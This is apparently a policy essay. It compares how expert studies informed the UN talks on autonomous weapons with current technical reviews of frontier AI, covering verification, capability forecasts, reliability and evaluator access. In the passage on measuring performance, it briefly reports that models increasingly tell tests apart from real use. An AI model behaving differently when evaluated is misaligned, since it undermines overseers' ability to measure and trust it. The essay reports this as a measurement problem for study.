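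The Red Cross and UNIDIR also recommended that weapons be predictable and understandable. The chair's draft in 2023 included that requirement, and the Red Cross noted that most delegations supported it, but the group left it out. Three years later the group removed much the same words again. The same experts had recommended the limits on time, area and target in the same forum over the same years. Under those limits, armies would do roughly what they already did with the Harpy and the Brimstone, but nobody knew how to guarantee predictability in software that learns.

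The limits also contain no numbers. A loitering weapon that hunts radars for nine hours, as one version of the Harpy can, complies with a limit on duration as long as someone chose the nine hours. Armies therefore supplied most of the content. The institutes added the wording and the argument that commanders should do deliberately, for legal reasons, what they had been doing for practical ones. This was a real contribution, but it required the armies to change very little.

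### Who changed position, and when

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, 19 states wanted a ban in October 2017, and 26 did by the following April. Later counts cover a broader group, the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) gives 42 states in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 by August 2026, 66 of them members of the convention. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the number a record.

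The two kinds of count are not comparable, but the second rose by about two-thirds in a year. Most of the technical papers came out between 2014 and 2020. The increase came later, when the draft was almost complete, the group's mandate was about to expire and AI-guided drones were widely used in Ukraine.

A few governments also changed their minds about definitions. Britain moved away from "higher level intent" after 2018. The United States had seen no need for a working definition, but by 2024 it had decided that the lack of one was causing problems. Russia rejected a definition based on targeting functions in 2018 and accepted one in 2026. Neither Russia nor the United States changed its position on whether to negotiate a treaty.

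### Experts who share an understanding

One theory in political science would give the studies most of the credit. Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) described networks of professionals who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and the policy they want. Haas argued that governments turn to these networks when they are unsure how a problem works, and that the networks' influence lasts if their members gain positions inside the state. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, published the same year, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. Adler argued that American strategists worked out the principles of arms control around 1960 and persuaded first their own government and then, over some years, their Soviet counterparts. In his account, those ideas prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

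If the theory holds for autonomous weapons, governments with close ties to the experts should change position first, and should do so after learning something new. There was certainly a network. Ludovic Righetti, who had spoken at the Red Cross meeting in 2014, and Martin Hagström, who later spoke at SIPRI's side event, both reviewed the 2017 study before publication. Netta Goussac worked on the 2020 report for the Red Cross and later helped write SIPRI's 2026 report on procurement. According to UNODA, she presented the SIPRI report to delegates that March.

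The network also had access to at least one influential government, the Netherlands, which helped pay for UNIDIR's project and SIPRI's study. A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, later wrote the rolling text. This connection is probably the most likely way the studies could have affected the outcome, but nothing shows that he drew on them in particular, and he also had to incorporate proposals from dozens of governments.

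The prediction about timing fails for treaty positions. After six years of technical papers, the group could not agree on anything in 2021. The prediction holds up better for definitions, since Britain, the United States and Russia all eventually accepted a functional description. But it is unclear whether the studies influenced the states or the other way round. Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledged that American technology and doctrine shaped much of the debate, and that their own chapter on military motives relied mainly on narratives from the US Department of Defense. They took their three kinds of definition from Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. The description the United States accepted was close to its own categories, and the ideas behind it had largely started in Washington. This is consistent with Adler's account, in which strategists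 also moved between government and research institutes.

### Governments that choose a convenient account

A more cynical explanation is that governments choose their policy first and then look for a technical account that supports it. If so, new facts should change the reasons a government gives but not its policy.

Russia kept opposing new restrictions even as its account of the weapons changed. In 2018 it argued that regulating lethal autonomous weapons was premature because they did not exist. On 8 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "already at this stage" Russia saw big advantages in them. Barth found a similar pattern in the test ban talks, where scientists looking at the same seismic data sided with their own governments.

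It is hard to tell delay from honest uncertainty. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded in 2017 that most states outside the group seeking a ban said they were not ready to discuss one because they were still trying to understand the implications of autonomy. That was reasonable at the time, and evidently true for some of them, since dozens of governments that had not asked for a ban later supported negotiations. But a government using uncertainty as an excuse would have said the same thing, so the only way to distinguish them is by what each did once it knew more.

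This explanation works well for the governments that kept their positions but poorly for those that changed them. It also doesn't easily explain why the United States changed its mind about definitions, unless it agreed only because the wording of paragraph 25 suited it. That is possible, but the United States had changed its view by 2024, before that wording existed.

### Campaigners who came first

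Human Rights Watch published its case for a ban in November 2012, before the CCW took up the subject and well before any institute briefed its delegates. Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" by the time of the first CCW meeting on the subject. If campaigners set the terms of the debate, it should have stayed on the subjects they raised, and the governments that changed position should mostly have been those without large arms industries.

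In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2020), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argued that activists had copied a method that worked for particular objects. Autonomy is a function that almost any weapon might have, so it is much harder to single out and ban. In a 2019 article, they had urged campaigners to base their case on human dignity, because the argument that the weapons are indiscriminate depends on how well they perform.

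The history supports them on both the agenda and the outcome, though the outcome was less favorable to the campaign. Boulanin and Verbruggen's second recommendation was to focus on the campaign's central idea, which delegates were already discussing. But neither the word "meaningful" nor a prohibition on targeting people got into the rolling text.

Campaigners also used the technical studies once they were published. In a briefing, UNA-UK (2018), a British association that supports the United Nations, called the 381 military systems in SIPRI's 2017 study "autonomous systems", although some of them use autonomy only to navigate. Campaigners who quote the study are easier to find than governments that changed their policy because of it.

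### Practice that makes the rule

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that armies create standards of acceptable behaviour by developing, testing and using weapons, mostly out of public view and without anyone proposing a rule. If they are right, one would expect the GGE to write down what well-armed states already did, and those states to change their positions least.

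This best fits the three limits and a characterization that resembles the American directive. The 2017 study also started from existing practice. Boulanin and Verbruggen expected most states and civil society experts to find most current weapons unproblematic, and suggested that delegates discuss why. They wanted to learn what made those weapons acceptable, but such a discussion can easily turn current military practice into the standard for what is allowed.

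The reaction to Ukraine does not fit the theory. Support for new rules rose as the drones spread, when the theory that use makes these weapons normal implies it would have fallen. Austria gave the rapid adoption of the technology as a reason to hurry.

### The veto

The last explanation does not depend on the studies persuading anyone. Under the consensus rule, a few determined governments can block a text whatever the others believe, so one would expect the wording to follow the least willing state even as the majority grows. After the March 2026 session, WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, warned states against getting caught up in deleting paragraphs. Six months later, states deleted several, and in November a majority that wanted the word "negotiate" had to accept "elaborate".

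The same consensus rule applied in 2021, when the group could not agree on conclusions, and in 2026, when it agreed on a full set of elements. The outcomes differed partly because of the chair's method and a mandate that left the legal form open, and partly because the United States had become willing to describe the subject. The rule gives the beliefs of four or five governments far more weight than those of a hundred others. The institutes wrote for every delegation, which was fair, but most of their readers had no intention of using a veto.

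### What delegates have said

Delegates have left little direct evidence of what persuaded them. When the chair presented the report on 8 September 2026, he thanked academics and the Red Cross, among others, for their contributions, and said part of the work's value lay in "the understanding we have built". Having run the process, he had every reason to describe it that way. Russia, Britain, Austria and China spoke after him and praised him. Britain asked that future talks keep drawing on legal, military and technical expertise, but none of the four named a study. Speeches of thanks are a poor guide to influence, since a diplomat who had learned a great deal from a SIPRI briefing would have no particular reason to mention it.

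Researchers have started to ask about national positions more systematically. ACGO's *Geneva* (2026), a short notice by an arms control research group at the University of Halle in Germany, describes a closed questionnaire that the team used to record them at the March 2026 session. The team also talked with delegations, especially those of Germany, Austria and the United States. The notice gives no results.

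Even with the results, a questionnaire about positions would show what governments' positions were that week but not how they reached them. To measure the studies' effect, someone would have to ask delegates what they had read, when their instructions changed and who in the capital changed them. During the drafting sessions of 2027 and 2028, the Halle team could ask the same delegations the same questions again, before and after a technical briefing.

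## 2023 to 2026: technical reviews for frontier AI diplomacy, and what the weapons record suggests for them

In November 2023, the same month the CCW's members asked the GGE for elements of an instrument, governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). They agreed to support a scientific review of what such models can do. Amandeep Singh Gill, the GGE's first chair, sat on the review's advisory panel in 2025 as the UN's nominee, and Stuart Russell and Pascale Fung, who had both briefed the GGE, were among the review's senior advisers. Diplomats now also receive reports from a UN panel and studies of how inspectors might check compliance with an AI agreement.

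### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the review that came out of the Bletchley summit. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024 with 75 contributors. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed in January 2025 with 96, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026 with more than 100. The British government supplies part of the secretariat, but the writers decide the content. Their mandate is to give policymakers evidence about general-purpose AI, and they do not recommend policies.

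Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on the drafts. In 2025 thirty countries nominated members, including the United States, which chose a Commerce Department official. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, not including the United States. Russia is on neither list. These are the two governments that Human Rights Watch named for weakening the GGE's text. A review probably has less effect on a government that took no part in it.

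The report summarises existing research and contains no model tests of its own. To avoid conflicts of interest, the interim edition took no input from companies. Reviewers of later editions included staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who know more about the most advanced models than outsiders do but work for companies with products to sell. The review process did not provide insight into unreleased models. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that policymakers and the public know little about how companies develop and test their most advanced systems, especially those used only internally.

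In October 2025 Bengio began publishing short "Key Updates" between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explains that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year.

*International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the review's published procedures, commits the writers to acknowledging where and why experts disagree. The interim edition did this on a page headed "Differing views". Both entries came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who thought the tone too negative. He worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then pay less attention. By 2026 researchers had measured some of the disagreement. They asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, and the median answer was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters,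 generalists with a strong record of prediction. Delegates who see both figures know how wide the gap is, whereas GGE delegates in 2017 and 2018 could just quote whichever panelist agreed with them.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the January 2025 edition on different grounds. It argues that the edition covers mainly technical ways to reduce risk, which are not designed to deal with the circumstances in which people use a system. The weapons talks give this criticism some support, since the GGE's limits on time, area and targets do not depend on how the software works.

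### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a second body in 2025. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is the preliminary report of its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Their terms last three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members include a Russian, two Americans and two Chinese, so the panel has links to governments that the other review has lost or never had. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement and to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

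The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the meeting discussed the findings in four thematic groups. According to the report's web page, the panel plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects, and its next annual report is due before the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, had recommended a faster schedule in which each working group would issue a report and then an update six months later, with special reports on urgent topics.

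Bengio leads both reviews, and at least four other members of the UN panel have advised on or helped write the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be, as was the case with SIPRI, the Red Cross and UNIDIR.

The panel had no privileged access to models. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so their governments have to rely on what others tell them.

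*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the panel's members are honest but criticises how they work. The researchers are at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Their main complaint is that the report presents a "broad consensus", while noting that no member need endorse every point, although the panel's mandate asks for disagreements too. They also point out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Germany had also paid for iPRAW and part of SIPRI's 2017 study.

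Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments will be able to filter the panel's findings. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, and the GGE's report lost "predictability" and "explainability" in much the same way. If an AI panel's summary needed the same approval, it would probably lose the technical terms its readers most need.

### Studies of how to verify an agreement

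The third kind of paper deals with verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) examines how countries could confirm each other's claims for three example policy goals. It finds that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical access, such as inspecting data centres, can often take their place. It therefore concludes that governments with enough political will could already have strong verification.

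That condition is the difficult part. The test ban talks stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept, and worries about secrets helped defeat the biological weapons protocol. Data centres also hold commercial secrets and may hold military ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives more attention to confidentiality. It draws on a literature review, interviews with 18 experts and a framework adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It rates each possible method on effectiveness, rate of false alarms, confidentiality, security, how quickly a government could set it up, and cost. It also examines ways to defeat the methods, lists open problems, and groups the better methods into six layers, so that one layer might catch what another missed.

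VEREX used similar criteria in the 1990s, though it assigned no detection rates. The new ratings come from reading and interviews, so they are still estimates. The seismologists learned what their network would miss by running it. Nobody has yet reported a comparable trial for AI, in which one side hides a training run and the other looks for it. Both studies are single papers with no announced schedule for revision. Neither required access to unreleased models, because both cover what an inspector could detect from chips, buildings and records.

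### Three sets of talks

In November 2026, governments announced three initiatives that such reviews could inform. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that the scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence, and he called for common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation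 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also repeated his call for a binding treaty on LAWS in that speech.

Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) names France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as signatories, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

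The phrase "where appropriate" leaves the signatories as much discretion as "where necessary" left states in the GGE's 2023 report. Burnham's demand that humans always keep control of AI raises the same question as the phrase "meaningful human control" did in 2014, namely what a person has to know and do for control to be real.

The schedule is also tight. If countries meet Guterres's deadline, they will finish in November 2027, and only one annual report from the UN panel is due before then. The CCW's members have been discussing LAWS since 2013.

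### How quickly the claims go out of date

Claims about frontier AI have gone out of date faster than the 2017 study's claims about weapons.

In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. In November 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, carried OpenAI's announcement that an upcoming model had scanned the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run on. OpenAI said the model, working by itself, found 948 flaws that would let a user with limited rights take over the machine, and wrote repairs that a human researcher checked. The 2024 finding was right when it was published but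 badly wrong within two and a half years.

Another claim lasted about three months after publication. The February 2026 edition lists solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The list also includes carrying out projects of several days independently, and that claim is harder to judge. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in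 11 days with Anthropic's model Claude. One engineer supervised, so the work may not count as independent.

The January 2025 edition was already partly out of date when it was published. Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI released test results for a model called o3 before publication. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep this in mind through the rest of the report. This handled the problem well, because the correction was dated and came before the claims it affected.

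In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. A briefing written in April and read in November would therefore have given half the latest rate. The October rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. These are one company's estimates on its own tasks, so they are better evidence of the speed of change than of what agents can do elsewhere.

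Forecasts are even more sensitive, because small differences compound. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could finish software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with 80 per cent success, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. Five months later the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months. If the length starts at 30 minutes in December 2025 and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 30 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes:

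| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| December 2026 | 1.6 hours | 4 hours |
| December 2027 | 5.4 hours | 32 hours |
| December 2028 | 18 hours | 256 hours |

Both columns are within the range that the panel gave. By the end of 2028 they differ by a factor of about fourteen, with one at two working days and the other at more than six working weeks. The trend might also break, since the 2026 edition warns that success rates fall as tasks get longer and that real projects are messier than test ones. Or progress may be speeding up. AI Forecast Ledger reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A negotiator would therefore learn very little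 from a single forecast date without the doubling time behind it.

### Best performance and reliability

The 30-minute figure depends on the success rate. The same study puts the length at just over two hours if agents only have to succeed half the time, and at about 25 minutes if they have to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Two delegates could therefore correctly quote very different lengths for the same models in the same month.

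Kelly and colleagues at Google measured this gap directly in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong, and gave them to 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. The average dropped to 86 per cent when an answer counted only if the model was right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of the question. Misread images caused 73 per cent of the errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks miss a model's worst performance because they measure only its best.

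A few percentage points matter because errors add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will complete five steps without error 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵), and fifty steps only 22 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent and an agent can sometimes correct itself, so this is only a rough guide.

Negotiators need the ceiling to judge the risk of misuse, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success. They also need the floor to judge proposals to rely on a system, for example to supervise other systems or control equipment. Delegates to the weapons talks needed the same distinction, because those who heard only that autonomous weapons were unreliable could wrongly conclude that armies would not use them.

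Both the ceiling and the floor are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues warn that a test can hardly prove that a model cannot do something, because results depend on the examples and the wording of the prompt. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A measured ceiling may therefore be too low, and a floor measured in a laboratory may be higher than the floor in real use.

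### Practices for people who brief negotiators

Six practices follow from the weapons record. Writers on AI have already recommended some of them, and the others are inferences.

A briefer should give the date of the evidence as well as the date of the claim. Boulanin and Verbruggen described computer vision "as of October 2017", but relied partly on a blog post from 2012. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a single cut-off date, December 2025, but some of its figures are older, such as a 2024 estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency. The rule that each claim should carry two dates is an inference, though it is close to Tucker and colleagues' proposal that the UN panel explain how it weighs where evidence comes from.

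Technical reviews should describe laboratory results and deployment in separate sentences. The 2017 study combined them in its passage on spotting suspicious behaviour. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between AI's test scores and its practical use the "evaluation gap", and they cite a trial in which experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it slowed them by 19 per cent on complex tasks. Frontier AI also has a stage that the weapons studies did not have to consider, in which a company uses a model internally for months before the public sees it. Reviewers who write about "current models" should specify whether they include models at this stage.

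Readers also need to know what would overturn a claim. The 2017 study forecast slow adoption unless there was a major war, but its summary left out that condition. Russia claimed that no LAWS existed and did not say what would overturn that claim. The case for stating such conditions in AI reviews is an inference from the weapons record, though investors do something similar. Benaich (2026) notes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that his team makes predictions each year and later grades them. Neither of the two official reviews appears to grade its earlier editions.

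Each claim should have a review date. Bengio and the Oxford researchers both recommend frequent updates, and the seismologists' repeated trials before 1996 are the best evidence that such updates work. But new data can unsettle talks, as the Hardtack II results did in 1959, and a government that wants to delay can ask to wait for the next edition. Fixing the dates in advance would help, because everyone would know when to expect new evidence, and a treaty could say what happens when it arrives. This is also an inference. The GGE's clause C, which lets states revise the description of LAWS, sets no date.

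Definitions should describe functions, as the GGE's paragraph 25 does, rather than an imagined machine, as China's five characteristics did. Developers and inspectors can count the computing power used to train a model, but a definition of frontier AI based on a training threshold would miss models that gain capability in other ways. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A smaller model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, sometimes from as few as 1,000 examples.

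Inspectors can see a data centre but not what its AI systems are capable of. Negotiators on AI may therefore have to choose, as the test ban negotiators did in 1963, between a rule that describes the danger and a rule that someone can enforce. They could avoid that choice by defining the obligation by function and using computing power only to decide whom to inspect first, though this is also an inference.

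Finally, reviewers should state what they left out. SIPRI's dataset omitted Turkey, Iran and Ukraine, and all three turned out to matter. In reviews of AI, the biggest omission is the models that companies have not released, followed by languages and countries that tests seldom cover. One study in the 2026 edition found that models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture but 12 per cent of those about Ethiopian culture. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to explain how it chose its topics, because readers cannot tell whether the emphasis on frontier risks reflects a judgement or the interests of prominent members.

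### One sentence from 2017, rewritten

Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that machine learning in weapons "remains, for now, limited to experimental research". The words "for now" are the only warning. With the practices above, the same finding might read:

> As of October 2017, open sources on the ten largest arms-producing countries, plus Sweden and China, contain no confirmed case of an army using machine learning to recognise targets in a weapon in service. The evidence comes from technical literature and a magazine article from 2016. The same software is improving quickly in laboratories. This survey did not cover Turkey, Iran, Ukraine or secret programmes. One confirmed use in combat would overturn the finding, and a major war between modern armies would make such a use much more likely. The finding is due for review by November 2018.

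The new version uses only information that was available in 2017, most of which appears elsewhere in the study. It predicts no better than the old one, but a delegate reading it in 2021 would have seen at once that the review was three years overdue. The finding would also have been harder to use as proof that the subject was hypothetical, because the new version includes the event that would change the answer.

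The new paragraph is longer than the original, which takes one line, and a delegate with twenty papers to read will not get through many paragraphs of that length. A summary could keep two parts: "As of October 2017, no army in the sample was known to use machine learning to recognise targets, but a major war could change that quickly."

### Is AI too different from weapons?

A sceptic could accept all this about drones and still doubt that it applies to frontier AI. Unlike a weapon, which has one purpose and belongs to an army, a general-purpose model belongs to a company and has thousands of uses, most of them harmless. The law of armed conflict covered LAWS before anyone discussed them, but no treaty of similar age and reach covers AI models. The weapons talks centred on a definition of two or three functions, and nobody can list everything that a general model does.

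The last point limits the advice to define by function. Rosert and Sauer similarly said that autonomy is harder to single out than a landmine. Negotiators could still name particular functions, such as finding flaws in software without human help, but they would be choosing from a long and growing list.

The other differences weaken the comparison less. The 2017 claims that have held up least well concerned machine learning, which is also the basis of frontier AI. If anything, its faster pace makes dates and review clauses more useful. However, the record gives no reason to expect better briefings to produce a treaty.

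Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a review that tracks capabilities closely is measuring the less important thing. Kapoor and Bommasani are writers of the 2026 edition and Narayanan is a senior adviser, so some contributors to the official reviews hold this view.

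Part of the weapons record supports them, since several armies cancelled work on autonomous loitering weapons. But the war in Ukraine overcame such caution within two or three years. Institutions can move slowly for a long time and then change very fast under pressure, and a review that tracked only adoption would have given no warning of the change.

Some effects also need very little organisational change. For example, one person can use a model to find flaws in the Linux kernel without retraining a workforce. AI companies seem to adopt AI faster than anyone, and METR attributes Anthropic's faster progress largely to its extensive use of AI in research. So the objection is a good reason to report adoption alongside capability, with its own date and evidence, but not to stop reporting capability.

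### Access to models, and evidence that nobody can publish

In 2024 the International AI Safety Report noted that companies often denied auditors the access they needed. That has begun to change. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to that of its own employees and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI, November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

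These assessors have access to information that is unavailable to the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. But each company chose its own assessors and agreed the terms with them. METR works inside both companies, so its judgement will carry a lot of weight in anything that negotiators read. Neither arrangement gives the assessors an official way to report to the UN panel. Creating one, perhaps as a short confidential briefing before each annual report, would take little effort and fill the largest gap in the panel's sample. This suggestion is an inference from the weapons studies, which depended on what armies and manufacturers chose to reveal.

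Governments also have unequal access to frontier models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. Other governments had to wait or ask Washington. In the test ban talks, both sides could at least argue over some of the same seismic readings.

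In an extreme case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

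No review could publish the evidence for this claim without helping attackers. The same problem arose in 1959, when the US government kept Latter's cavity theory secret, so nobody outside the government could check his figures.

The cryptography announcement has gone better so far. The companies admitted they were withholding something. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Both companies also now plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned, which is some evidence that they believe what they say.

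A review could report such a finding without revealing its contents, but it would need to state who holds the evidence, which outsider has checked it, what that person concluded, and when somebody will decide whether to publish it. Most governments cannot count on a briefing like the one Britain received. They would have to trust a British or American agency, unless the UN panel had a few members who could read the evidence in confidence and vouch for it to the rest.
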